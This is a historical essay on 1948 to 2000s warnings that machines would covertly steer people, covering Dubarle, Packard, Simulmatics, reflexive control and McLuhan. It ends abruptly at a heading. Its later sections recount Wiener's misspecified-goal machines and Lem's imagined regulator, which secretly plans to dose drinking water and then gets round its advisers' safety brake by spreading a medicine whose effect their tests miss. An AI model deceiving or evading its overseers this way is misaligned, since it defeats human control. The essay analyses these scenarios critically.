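# Early warnings that machines would covertly steer human thought, from the 1960s to the 2000s, and what came of them

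## What the warnings claimed and how to test them

Between the 1960s and the 2000s, a scattered group of mathematicians, computer scientists, social scientists and essayists warned that machines would change what people believe, feel or want without them noticing. Some feared governments with computers, others feared software companies, and a few thought a machine might steer people without being asked to. Critics replied that human opinion is much harder to change than these writers assumed.

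### What counts as covert influence

Covert influence means changing what someone believes, feels, wants or does while at least one of its source, aim or effect stays hidden from that person.

With a hidden source, people do not know who or what is acting on them: a hotel owner posts a glowing review of the hotel under the name of an invented guest. With a hidden aim they know who is speaking but not what the talk is for, as when a shop assistant warmly recommends the camera that happens to pay the highest commission. A hidden effect is less familiar. The journalist Vance Packard, in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), described a trial in which an American research firm gave housewives three boxes of detergent and asked them, after a few weeks, which was best for delicate clothing. The women complained that the powder in the yellow box was too strong, and some said it had ruined their clothes.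 The powder in the blue box left the washing dirty, many of them said, while the one in a blue box with splashes of yellow was "wonderful". All three boxes held the same detergent. The colour had changed the women's judgment, and they put the change down to the powder. (The firm had also let them think that the powders differed, so the trial itself had a hidden aim. The same box on a shop shelf would hide only its effect.)

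Open persuasion has none of these features. Someone who hears a candidate argue for lower taxes knows who is talking and why, and can usually tell afterwards whether the speech changed their mind. Coercion is also open, because a threat works only on someone who is aware of it. Surveillance gathers information that can later be used to influence people, but it need not change them. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, made this last distinction in Le Monde in 1980, writing that machines for governing were not in themselves machines for influencing. He reported that the average French person already appeared in about two hundred files, and that computerisation was tightening control by making it harder to cheat. The French technology critics Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted his article in *Règne machinal* (2021).

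Manipulation and covert influence only partly overlap. Definitions of manipulation vary, but a common one is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. By that definition, a sound argument from a hidden author is covert but not manipulative, while a relative who openly uses guilt to pressure someone is still manipulating them.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

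The idea of steering a population by computer reached newspaper readers when hardly any machine existed that would now be called a computer. On 28 December 1948, Le Monde printed an article about *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a keen interest in logic. In that book, published the same autumn, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had announced a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts Dubarle's article among the very first responses to the book in the general press.

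Dubarle based his idea of a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, on technology that either existed or seemed close. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot who knew he was under fire would fly next, which suggested that a machine could forecast human behaviour, at least in probabilities. A chess machine, which looked feasible, would show that a machine could also choose the most favourable move. John von Neumann's theory of games connected the two, because Dubarle thought that public affairs resembled games with many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned such a machine would collect data on production, markets and opinion, use average human psychology to predict what was likely to happen next, and act on the prediction. The state would then be the shrewdest player in every game, able to make all the others choose between ruin and cooperation with the plan.

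That choice is open coercion. Dubarle raised the possibility of covert steering when he discussed his doubts. He observed that people react to each result and so change the rules of the game. His example was the Gallup poll's failure to foresee President Truman's victory a few weeks earlier. In the full French text, which Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint, he named two conditions that could keep the forecasts stable. In the first, the mass of players stays sufficiently unaware, and informed players exploit this and perhaps organise some means of paralysing the consciousness of the masses. In the second, people show enough goodwill to leave decisions to a few privileged leaders. The second condition requires no secrecy, but under the first the machine relies on concealment, because people who do not notice what is happening to them do not react and so do not spoil the forecast.

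Dubarle did not expect any of this soon, and he quickly backed away from it. Triclot cites the September 1950 issue of the review *Esprit*, where Dubarle wrote that the resources for scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think the matter over. His editor at *Esprit*, Albert Béguin, took up the political warning in his place.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular account of cybernetics, answered Dubarle after quoting him at length. In the wording of the 1954 revised edition, he did not find the governing machine frightening as an independent power, because it was far too crude to show a thousandth of the purposive behaviour of a human being. He feared that one person or a group might use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everybody else. He also feared that political leaders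 would control populations with techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, reads the passage as a warning of manipulation, but Wiener wrote more broadly of control, and his second danger does not require a machine.

Wiener was also reassured that the machine could not yet account for the enormous range of human variation, and that it could dominate only a society whose members had become statistically alike. A change in either the machines or society could make this reassurance out of date. He still worried about the present, because he thought a sort of governing machine was already at work on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of groups of policy-makers who applied game theory to war, economic conflict and propaganda. He believed, on evidence he said lay more in deeds than in words,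 that the Russians had refined the theory by treating their opponents' psychological limits, especially their fatigue, as part of the game.

A few pages earlier in the same chapter, Wiener raised a separate problem that he did not connect with Dubarle. A machine that learns to play chess may turn without notice into a machine that does something else, unless its builders have fixed the rules of chess in it as constraints. The helpless tool would then no longer serve its owner's purpose, and knowing who controls it would no longer be enough to know what it does.

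### Packard, Vicary and the public fear

Advertising, more than cybernetics, made hidden influence a popular fear. Packard's book came out in April 1957, reached the top of the New York Times list that August, and had three million copies in print by 1975. It was about motivation research, in which psychologists tried to find out what customers wanted but could not or would not say. They used methods from the psychiatric clinic, including long unstructured interviews, ink-blot tests and occasionally hypnosis. Advertisers then based their appeals on the answers. Packard wrote that these efforts typically took place "beneath our level of awareness".

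In one of his cases, a Chicago agency wanted mothers to give their small daughters home permanents, a treatment for curling hair. It gave little girls picture tests and unfinished sentences, presented as games, and concluded that they associated straight hair with being lonely and unloved. The agency then made a television commercial meant to stir the same childhood worry in the mothers, with a child psychologist checking every line. The girls were not told the purpose of the games. The mothers could see who was selling what to them, but if the commercial worked as intended, they did not see why it moved them.

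Packard was more careful about whether the method worked than his reputation suggests. He said that most advertisers still did a straightforward job and treated the public as rational, and he gave a whole chapter to doubts about the method. Wallace Wulfeck, who led an industry committee on motivation research, had by late 1954 found no study of this kind with more than two hundred subjects. In 1956 he knew of only one attempt to validate any of the techniques, because companies would pay for campaigns but not for checking the research behind them. The research director of an agency that had made nearly a hundred such studies admitted that 20 to 30 per cent of its investigations turned up nothing useful. Much of the evidence of success in the book comes from people who sold the service. For instance, a consultant reported that a margarine maker's sales rose each time he enlarged the four-leaf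 clover on the package, but Packard doesn't say what sales would have been otherwise.

Near the end of the book, Packard speculated that "biocontrol" might replace psychology by the year 2000. He quoted an engineer who in 1956 had imagined surgeons fitting infants with electrodes so that state transmitters could direct their perceptions and movements. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hidden Persuaders*, many people already feared, as the Cold War intensified, that governments would take over the advertisers' techniques for their own ends.

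In mid-1956 the London Sunday Times reported that a cinema in New Jersey was flashing ice-cream advertisements too briefly for anyone to notice, and that ice-cream sales had gone up. Packard asked a specialist in motivation research about the report, who was sceptical. He also asked the newspaper, whose spokesman said that its authorities would not come any further into the open. On 12 September 1957 a market researcher named James Vicary called a press conference to launch a company that would sell the technique. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* says that Vicary described a six-week test, also in a New Jersey cinema, in which a projector flashed an order to drink Coke or eat popcorn every five seconds, each time for 1/3,000 of a second. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* reports that he claimed the test raised popcorn sales by 57.5 per cent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1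 per cent.

A subliminal message of this sort, one too brief or faint to perceive consciously, would be covert in all three ways. The viewer would see no advertiser, no sales pitch and no reason for feeling thirsty. In January 1958 Vicary demonstrated the device to members of Congress, officials and reporters, though he never explained how he had controlled his test, as First Things' *Eat Popcorn* recounts. American broadcasters banned the technique that June. In 1962, four years after the ban, Vicary told the trade paper Advertising Age that his firm had done only the research it needed to file a patent, and that it had too little data to mean anything. Later accounts, including Scientific American's, say more bluntly that he admitted faking the study. In either version, his claim had no foundation.

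Other researchers looked for the effect, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal*, there is no known successful replication in conditions resembling real advertising. The entry cites a 1996 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which Charles Trappey found a negligible difference between people who received subliminal messages and those who did not. A 1999 article from the Center for Inquiry acknowledged the lack of good evidence but argued that subliminal persuasion might be less far-fetched than some sceptics supposed.

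### Five warnings and one objection

Later writers developed these ideas in several ways. The Simulmatics Corporation's computer simulation of American voters was a commercial form of Dubarle's governing machine. Wiener, in a 1960 article, and the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in 1964, both considered machines that would steer people without anyone intending it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw people credit his conversation program, ELIZA, with an understanding it did not have. Two other warnings concerned commercial software designed to change its users' habits, and an artificial intelligence that could persuade people to serve its goals.

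| Warning | Who does the steering | Mechanism | What is hidden | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and campaigns | Officials, parties, foreign adversaries | Computer models of a public or an opponent, used to choose what to tell them | The aim, and sometimes the source | Leaders will steer people whose choices still feel free |
| Steering without intent | Nobody in particular | A machine adjusts people's circumstances until it reaches a set goal | The source and the effect | Society will drift where no one chose to take it |
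| Self-deception about machines | The users themselves | Replies that resemble conversation | The effect, and the true nature of the source | People will trust programs with matters that need human judgment |
| Everyday software | Companies and designers | Products built to change attitudes or behaviour | The aim, and often the effect | Influence will become a routine feature of ordinary products |
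| Advanced AI as a persuader | The AI system | Argument and psychological skill beyond the human level | The aim | People will do what the system wants and think it their own decision |

Each warning could be true or false independently of the others. If a party gets better computers, the first warning becomes more plausible, but this has no bearing on the second. The third would be true even of a program with no persuasive skill, because the user supplies the illusion.

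All five claims face the objection that the effects would be small. Several reasons for thinking so had been given by 1957, some of them by the people raising the alarm. Dubarle saw that people respond to being steered and so upset the calculation. Wiener relied on human variety. Packard's critics pointed out that a purchase depends on the quality of the product, its position on the shelf and the volume of advertising, so any single hidden appeal can have little effect. One brewery's marketing director thought that free gifts sold more beer than appeals to the unconscious did. The disagreement is partly about scale. An influence too weak to matter to any one person can still decide a close election, so a sceptic and an alarmed observer may accept the same measurement and disagree about what it means.

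### Four tests

Whether a warning came true is really four questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

1. Does the capability exist? The machine has to be able to perform the operation that the warning describes, such as forecasting how a group will vote or holding a conversation.
2. Does anyone use it outside the laboratory? Contracts, product documents and admissions count here. A demonstration to reporters does not.
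3. Has anyone measured an effect? This takes a comparison between people exposed to the influence and similar people who were not. A laboratory result counts for less than one from ordinary life.
4. Is it hidden from those affected? The question has to be put separately for source, aim and effect, and often the only way to answer it is to ask the people themselves.

Vicary's projector passes the first test because the device existed, and on its own terms it passes the fourth because it could flash words that no audience would notice. It fails the third. Motivation research passes the second test, since a trade journal found in 1955 that a third of the leading merchandisers on its panel were getting such studies from their agencies. But customers bought it mostly on its sellers' word, and wide use is weak evidence of effect because customers can go on paying for something that does not work.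 By contrast, the detergent trial found an effect that the women were unaware of, but it was only a trial.

The third and fourth tests also make each other harder to apply. If an influence hides its effect well, the people it has changed cannot report the change, so neither their denials nor their lack of complaint shows whether it worked. Only a comparison with unexposed people can show that, and it often needs records that the company or government doing the influencing keeps private. Results also come in different units. Vicary's 57.5 per cent was a rise relative to earlier sales, which sounds large even when the sales were tiny. Studies of opinion more often report percentage points. A candidate who goes from 40 to 44 per cent of the vote gains four points, or 10 per cent more votes if turnout stays the same.

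A missing measurement is also different from a measurement that finds no effect. Packard gives no figures for how the home-permanent commercial affected the mothers who watched it, so that claim remains open. Researchers tested subliminal advertising repeatedly and found almost no effect.

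## The warning that governments and campaigns would steer the public by computer

Eleven years after Dubarle described his governing machine, Ed Greenfield, an American advertising man, tried to sell a modest version of one. In 1959 he founded the Simulmatics Corporation with social scientists including Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Greenfield told investors that the company would engage "principally in estimating probable human behavior by the use of computer technology", according to GPB's review of *If Then*, the historian Jill Lepore's 2020 book on the company.

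Greenfield started with elections because data on them was available. In Data & Society's *We Don’t Want the Program* (2020), an interview about her book, Lepore pointed out that voting was one of the few kinds of behaviour that were well documented in the 1950s, in census tables, opinion polls and election returns. The company thought that a model that could predict votes could later predict what people would buy.

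The first client was the Democratic National Committee, and the first study was of Black voters. They had left the Democrats for Dwight Eisenhower in huge numbers during the 1950s, and George Gallup, the country's best-known pollster, did not interview them. Greenfield, a committed supporter of civil rights, proposed to simulate the 1960 election with Black voters included. He hoped to influence politicians first, by showing the Democratic nominee the results as a reason to take a stronger position on civil rights.

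### How the model worked

The program, which came to be known as the People Machine, ran on surveys of more than 100,000 people, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine*. The company's scientists sorted respondents into 480 types by traits such as region, religion, income and sex, rather than following individual voters. One type was "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". The scientists could then work out how each type tended to vote and what its members thought about an issue.

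To test a campaign theme, they also needed a rule for turning opinions into votes. *Election Simulation* (1965), an article in a European sociology journal, discusses one such rule, an equation for Protestant Republicans. The equation started from the 1956 election, which Eisenhower had won by a landslide, so it already leaned towards Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate in 1960, before anyone added a campaign theme.

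To see what the rule does, suppose that one type had split evenly between the parties last time, and that a quarter of its Democrats and a quarter of its Republicans dislike the idea of a Catholic president. If the rule moves every Democrat with that dislike to Nixon, then John F. Kennedy, a Catholic, drops from 50 to 37.5 per cent of the type. If it moves only half of them, he gets almost 44 per cent. Nobody could tell from the polls which rule was right, because people had given their views on a Catholic president before they had to vote on one. The social scientists therefore had to assume how voters would react, and the computer did the sums. The last step was to add up the types in proportion to their numbers in each state.

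The data were also thin, with a hundred thousand interviews divided among 480 types, or about 208 each. When opinion is evenly split, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Pollsters also don't ask every question in every survey. If only one interview in ten had included a question about a Catholic president, the average type would have had about 21 answers and a margin of error of more than twenty points, and rare types would have had an even larger one.

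This matters less for a forecast of the whole country, because chance errors in separate types partly cancel when added together. A mistaken rule would still distort the forecast, because it pushes many types in the same direction. But a campaign that wanted to send a special message to Midwestern, rural, Protestant women on low incomes would have had to rely on that one type, where the numbers were weakest. Some of the interviews were also several years old by 1960. *Election Simulation* notes that people's answers had shifted over time, though tests gave some suggestion that the types kept a steady relation to one another.

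The article compared the simulation's forecasts with state results using two measures. Correlation shows whether Kennedy did better in the states where the model predicted he would. Root-mean-square error shows the typical size of the forecast errors, giving more weight to large ones. A model that ranks the states correctly but puts Kennedy ten points too high in all of them can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A model can also have a fairly high correlation without any insight into the campaign, because states that lean Democratic in one election tend to do so in the next. Even an excellent forecast would show only that the machine could predict votes, while the public was alarmed that it might change voters' minds.

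### What the machine told Kennedy

Simulmatics produced three reports for the Kennedy campaign. The big question was whether Kennedy would lose the election because of his religion. The company answered that he had already lost most of the votes he was going to lose over it. It predicted that bitter attacks on his Catholicism would now help him, because Catholics and other people who resented open prejudice would rally to him. It therefore advised that it made no sense to "brush the religious issue under the rug".

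Kennedy did confront the issue, and he won very narrowly. In late December 1960, Harper's Magazine published a story by a freelance writer, Thomas Morgan, that credited the victory to a secret computer. In *Before Google and Facebook* (2020), Mnookin recounts Morgan's claim that the machine had recommended a firm stand on civil rights and a direct answer to anti-Catholic bigotry, and that Kennedy had done both. A wire service reported that his top advisers had used a "robot campaign strategist." Kennedy's press secretary denied it, saying, "We did not use the machine," and added that the studies had not been made for the campaign.

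Both sides had reasons to misstate the reports' influence. Greenfield needed customers and, in Lepore's words, "didn't believe in bad publicity", while a president-elect would not want people to think a computer had chosen his principles. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a tiny company paved the way for Big Tech* (2020) states that the campaign followed the recommendation on religion, but Kennedy may have had other reasons for doing so. Lepore found that much of the advice was "fairly commonplace political wisdom" among the people around him. The campaign also had its own pollster, Louis Harris, and had already met anti-Catholic feeling in the West Virginia primary, which Altschuler examines in *The First Modern Presidential Campaign*. Kennedy won by so little that almost anything he did can be called decisive, and the claim that the three reports decided the election can't be refuted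 because nobody can rerun it without them.

A candidate who speaks publicly about religious prejudice is persuading people openly, so the advice was hardly sinister. The only thing his listeners did not know was that a computer simulation had favoured the speech. The method also soon became public. *The Simulmatics Project* (1961) appeared in the academic journal Public Opinion Quarterly the year after the election, and a book followed from MIT's press in 1964.

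Even so, Spicer (2020), in *The People Machine*, describes near-universal condemnation of what looked like an unfair advantage, gained by sorting people into categories as if they were things. One Democrat had objected when the project was still a proposal. Greenfield sent it in 1959 to Newton Minow, an adviser to Adlai Stevenson, the party's nominee in the two previous presidential elections. Minow passed it on to a colleague with the opinion that such a thing "(a) cannot work, (b) is immoral, (c) should be declared illegal".

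Minow's first point is in tension with his third, because there seems little need to ban a machine that has no effect. One could reconcile them by holding that the attempt is wrong whether or not it succeeds, or by suspecting that the machine might work one day.

### Burdick's new underworld

The best-known warning about Simulmatics was *The 480* (1964), a novel by Eugene Burdick, a political theorist at the University of California, Berkeley. Burdick had worked for Greenfield in 1956 and was asked to join the new company, but he wrote the book against it instead. In the novel, named after the voter types, a group of Republican insiders hires a firm called Simulation Enterprises to get its candidate elected. Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018) notes that the characters take their inspiration from what Simulmatics did for Kennedy.

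Burdick described a "new underworld" of "innocent and well-intentioned people who work with slide rules and calculating machines and ...". He wrote that many had doctorates and that none he had met had "malignant political designs on the American public". But he thought they might "radically reconstruct the American political system" and "build a new politics" without realizing it.

Burdick thought that decent people could do the damage while solving a technical problem, whereas Wiener worried about a person or group that wanted more control over everyone else. The Simulmatics scientists, as Lepore portrays them, fit Burdick's description rather well. She describes idealists who wanted a stronger Democratic position on civil rights and did not think through the implications of their work.

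Burdick's second objection, as Lepore reconstructs it in the Data & Society interview, was more to the sorting of voters than to the simulation. If a campaign divides the population into types and fits a message to each, voters learn to vote as members of a type. Burdick believed that voters in a representative government should instead consider who would best serve everyone, which they cannot easily do if no candidate has ever told them, "Here is my vision for everyone."

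The second objection is harder to answer with statistics. A campaign that misjudges what Midwestern Protestants want to hear has still addressed them separately, so the harm Burdick had in mind does not depend on an accurate model. Tailoring also conceals something that a public speech does not, because someone who receives a tailored message can see who sent it and what it asks for, but not what the same candidate is telling other people. Politicians had spoken differently to farmers and to factory workers long before computers, and it is not obvious when finer sorting becomes a new kind of politics. The 1960 campaign was still well short of that, since the recommendation on religion concerned something Kennedy would say to the whole country.

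### A company that overpromised

Burdick's thriller portrayed the machine as effective and sinister, but the company's other work suggests that he overstated its effectiveness. According to Library Journal's review of *If Then*, the New York Times hired Simulmatics to help with its coverage of the 1962 elections and got a "disorganized shambles". Lyndon Johnson's campaign turned the company down in 1964. Lepore says the company was struggling by the middle of the decade because most of its projects needed more data than anyone had, and computers were too slow and expensive to make the business profitable.

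In 1965, during the Vietnam War, Simulmatics opened an office in Saigon. There it collected and analysed the opinions of South Vietnamese peasants for the US Department of Defense, which wanted to know whether it was winning their "hearts and minds". The company earned a lot of money but delivered little of value, and the Pentagon eventually cancelled the contract. Some officials found the work overpriced and sloppy, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *If Then*. Simulmatics also tried to predict race riots in American cities, and once wrongly forecast that a riot would start at 11 p.m. on a Sunday. The company went bankrupt in 1970.

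In Lepore's summary, "Data was scarce. Models were weak. Computers were slow." The Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN* (2020), the announcement of a talk with her, calls the effect on the 1960 election overstated and reports that the company's scientists believed they had invented "the A-bomb of the social sciences". As with motivation research a few years earlier, the people who sold the technique and the people who feared it agreed on how powerful it was, and the fear helped sell it.

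Simulmatics did real work, unlike Vicary, and its failures do not show that the idea was unsound. Lepore believes that everything the company did badly has since been done well, and she calls the story an unexploded landmine. Her claim needs evidence from the later period, when firms such as Cambridge Analytica had data on tens of millions of people. The record from the 1960s shows only that a party and a government department paid for computer models of the public. Nobody showed that a model had changed what the public thought.

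### Reflexive control

Simulmatics tried to predict how voters would respond to a message. A group of Soviet theorists had a more ambitious aim, which they called reflexive control. They wanted to choose an opponent's decision for him and have him reach it on his own. Chotikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, a study for the US military, defines it as conveying specially prepared information to a partner or an opponent "to incline him to voluntarily make the predetermined decision". V. A. Lefebvre, a key figure in the theory, had helped to develop it for the Soviet military and by 1986 was living and working in the United States.

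The definition implies a sequence of steps. In an invented example, a commander plans to attack in the south and wants the enemy to move his reserves north. He first has to work out what the enemy general knows, what he fears, and how he weighs one report against another. He also has to work out what the general thinks of him, because a general who expects tricks will read the same report differently. (The control is "reflexive" because each side reasons about the other's reasoning.) The commander then looks for information that, added to what the general already believes, would make moving north seem sensible. This might be radio traffic from a northern army that does not exist. Finally, he lets the enemy discover it through a source the enemy trusts.

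The plan manipulates the enemy general by exploiting his reasoning, unlike the appeals to buried childhood worries that Packard described, which bypass it. The general reasons well, perhaps very well, and the plan depends on this because a general who reasoned badly would be hard to predict. Unlike the other players in Dubarle's scheme, he feels no pressure.

Lefebvre, writing about propaganda aimed at the West, said the method's main condition of success was "masking the very fact of influence". His example was the suggestion that Soviet and American societies are much alike, since both have red tape, both want peace, and people are the same deep down. He argued that an audience that accepts this will not doubt the sincerity of the Soviet representatives who say it. Chotikul connects this point with what the game theorist Martin Shubik called external symmetry, a player's assumption that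 an opponent he knows little about resembles him in every respect that the rules leave open. Shubik warned that the assumption leaves a player unprepared because it ignores differences of culture, character and skill.

Reflexive control was a Soviet programme as well as a subject of warnings. Chotikul reports that Colonel-General V. V. Druzhinin of the Soviet General Staff was interested in the theory, and that it had reportedly become top secret in the few years before she wrote. She also suggests that cybernetics, which reached Soviet theorists in the late 1950s, played an important part in turning an old practice into a formal theory. If so, Wiener's science contributed to the kind of work he had suspected the Russians of doing in 1950.

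A general's interest and a secrecy stamp show that Soviet officers took the theory seriously. They are weaker evidence that it worked, since armies also classify ideas that don't work. Chotikul calls her study exploratory. She based it mainly on published Soviet and Western writing and on interviews with two émigrés, and she hypothesised that the theory was further advanced than the West realised.

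Masking also makes the claim hard to test. A Soviet visitor who sincerely wanted peace would have said the same things as one following a propaganda plan. Chotikul held that all information the Soviets released to the West had propaganda value, and on that assumption no friendly remark can count against the theory. She observed that many well-informed Americans, some of them in government, had come to think the United States more aggressive about nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. She thought them naive and believed that the Soviets encouraged such misperceptions. Some of these Americans may have been under Soviet influence without knowing it, while others may have looked at the two countries' arsenals and disagreed with her. There is no way to tell how many belonged to each group without comparing them with people who had not encountered the propaganda.

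### McLuhan's emotional climate

Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English famous for his theories about the media, went further than the strategists. In a 1969 interview with Playboy, he proposed that computers could manage the mood of entire nations. He said there was "nothing at all difficult" about it, and that anyone who understood cybernetics would realise it could already be done.

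McLuhan's proposal rests on his belief that a medium changes people through its form, and that its content matters about as much as the lettering on the casing of an atomic bomb. In his view, print had made Western people detached and individualistic, and television was making them tribal again. Someone who wanted to alter a population's state of mind could therefore leave the programmes alone and change how much people watched or listened. In his examples, a computer might cut television in Italy by five hours during an election to get people to read newspapers, or add 25 hours in Venezuela to cool feelings that radio had heated up the month before. With all the media coordinated like this, whole cultures could be programmed "to improve and stabilize their emotional climate", much as governments were learning to keep economies in balance.

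Most people would not notice the effect. McLuhan thought a new medium numbs the people who use it, so that they are as unaware of its effects as a fish is of water. An Italian viewer would know there was less television that week, but not that the cut had changed how he felt about the election. The aim would be hidden too, unless the authorities announced it.

The interviewer, Eric Norden, asked how this differed from brainwashing. McLuhan replied that the question showed the usual panic over unexplored technology. He granted that the panic might be justified and that such programming could be brainwashing "or far worse", but he thought the reaction was useless. Although he believed societies could be programmed humanely, he said he did not want to end up like a Hiroshima physicist praising nuclear energy in the first days of August 1945. He thought the best civil defence was to understand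 what media do to people.

McLuhan also tried to reassure people by comparing the fear of a programmed environment to a fear that a city's lighting system would stop residents from adjusting their own lamps. The comparison does not fit his theory. People can adjust a lamp because they can see how bright it is, but he had just argued that they cannot see what a medium is doing to them. He was also inconsistent about who would be in charge. He said the content of the programming was "in our own hands", but when Norden pressed him he replied that he was "not advocating anything" and could not have stopped the trend if he had opposed it.

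Little suggested that McLuhan's proposal was possible in 1969. Regulating a nation's mood as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature would have required a running measure of the nation's feelings, some knowledge of how many hours of television produce how much calm, and authority over every broadcaster in the country. He addressed none of these in his answer. In the same conversation he predicted that New York and Los Angeles would disappear, that the car would soon be obsolete and that elections would lose their meaning, so it is hard to know how literally he wanted to be taken. He called his statements probes and said he was ready to junk any of them.

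## The warning that a machine would steer people without anyone intending it

Dubarle's governing machine, the Simulmatics program and McLuhan's computer for managing national moods all needed somebody who wanted to steer other people. Wiener had noticed in 1950 that a learning machine might drift from its owner's purpose, and he developed this into an argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people concluded from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed the danger.

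### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Wiener's counterexample was checkers, for which IBM had developed learning programs. A simple program gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely they can move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews past games, works out which weights fit the wins better than the losses, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours, such a program could beat the person who had written it, although nobody had put in the winning weights.

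Wiener thought people could probably understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. An off switch does not solve this problem, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because the patient gets no signals from the muscles and tendons about the body's position.

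The delay matters most when the machine has the wrong goal. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. Wiener found the same pattern in "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He advised people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running to make sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

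Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed. In a reply that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Two decades later, in draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still called the fears largely unjustified and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

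Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine having one. The bottle factory ruins its owner by following its instructions exactly. The two men disagreed about whether writing a program's rules gives the programmer control over its results. Samuel's own program suggests that it does not, since he could specify how the weights would change without knowing what values they would reach. Samuel's complaint about blame is stronger, because an owner who sets a foolish goal has made the mistake himself. Wiener partly agreed. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger of computers getting the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness".

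These machines make bottles or fight wars. They don't change anyone's mind, and sooner or later everybody can see the results. Wiener came closer to covert influence in an aside about slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought a slave could not be completely both. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated the actions of a duller Roman master. That slave presumably knew what he was doing, whereas Lem imagined a machine that dominates its masters without knowing it.

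### Lem's steel mill

Lem learned cybernetics from Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Majewski recounts in *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018) that Lem, then a young physician, read it slowly with a dictionary, teaching himself English as he went. Lem devoted several chapters of *Summa Technologiae*, a long treatise on future technology first published in Poland in 1964, to machines that regulate factories and societies. The English translation follows the 1974 edition, which Lem had revised, so some of the wording may be newer than the argument.

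Lem started from the black box, a device whose users know what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. The human body is one, because people can jump over a ditch without knowing how to write down the mechanics of the jump. Engineers at the time were building black boxes that were still simple enough to describe mathematically. He expected this to change, because only a very complex regulator could manage something as complex as a society. Such a regulator would have no algorithm, by which he meant a fixed recipe that lets people predict each step. It would learn from its mistakes, and it might act differently if the same situation came up twice.

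Lem's first case was a steel mill with an artificial "brain", proposed by Stafford Beer, a pioneer of cybernetics in industry. Like a living organism, the mill would respond to every disturbance, such as more expensive ore or weaker demand, by reorganising itself to restore balance. Beer left the most general decisions to a board of owners, but Lem thought this did little to solve the problem. A brain that cuts wages or lays off workers for the sake of efficiency is already making moral decisions. It might also bankrupt every competitor and bring down the national economy by doing its job too well. If it had to refer each such decision to a manager, it would no longer regulate itself. Nor could the designers rely on it to consider the workers, because a mill that did so would be a different, less efficient device.

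An obvious remedy is to place a second machine above the first, with labour law and fair competition in its program. Lem called this the Regulator of the Highest Kind. Its designers would intend it to rule only the black boxes of individual companies, but he doubted that it could do so without also ruling people.

### The water supply and the tooth medicine

Lem gives the regulator a goal that few people would object to, a high and stable standard of living, which it reaches after a series of crises. Its forecasts then show that the population is growing faster than the economy can provide for, so living standards will begin to fall, perhaps next year, perhaps in thirty years. Around the same time it receives information about a chemical that does no harm to health but leaves women able to conceive on only a few days a year. The regulator decides to put tiny doses into the whole country's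 drinking water. It has to do this in secret, because people who knew would drink from rivers and wells. Dubarle had seen the same difficulty in 1948, that people who notice the steering upset the forecast.

Lem calls this kind of rule "cryptocracy" and supposes that the designers have guarded against it. They have programmed the regulator to publish every change before making it, and human advisers can stop it with a safety brake. The advisers block the plan for the water.

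But few later proposals will be as plainly objectionable as a secret contraceptive, so in most cases the advisers will not know whether to use the brake. If they use it too often, the machine no longer regulates anything and society falls into chaos. Lem also wondered whose interests the advisers would represent. In the United States, he suggested, such a body would block free health care, much as Congress had blocked President Kennedy.

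The regulator still has its goal, and it learns from each refusal. It may try to get people to marry later, or make small families financially attractive. If neither works, it will try something more roundabout. Lem's hypothetical example is a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation. The mutation lowers fertility only in combination with a second one, which comes from a drug that men have been taking for years against baldness.

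The regulator has no information about genes. It finds only that use of the tooth medicine correlates with slower population growth, and it reports this to the advisers. They test the medicine on animals, which do not take anything for baldness, and conclude that it does not reduce fertility. The regulator then spreads the medicine by every means it has. Both mutations become common, they meet more and more often, and population growth slows.

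An effect of this kind is easy to miss at first. Suppose for simplicity that fertility falls only in people who carry both mutations, and that a tenth of the population carries each one, independently. One person in a hundred then has both. If the regulator spreads the tooth medicine until half the population carries its mutation, that rises to one in twenty. The medicine is still harmless on its own, so it would pass a second round of animal tests.

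### A ruler that hides nothing

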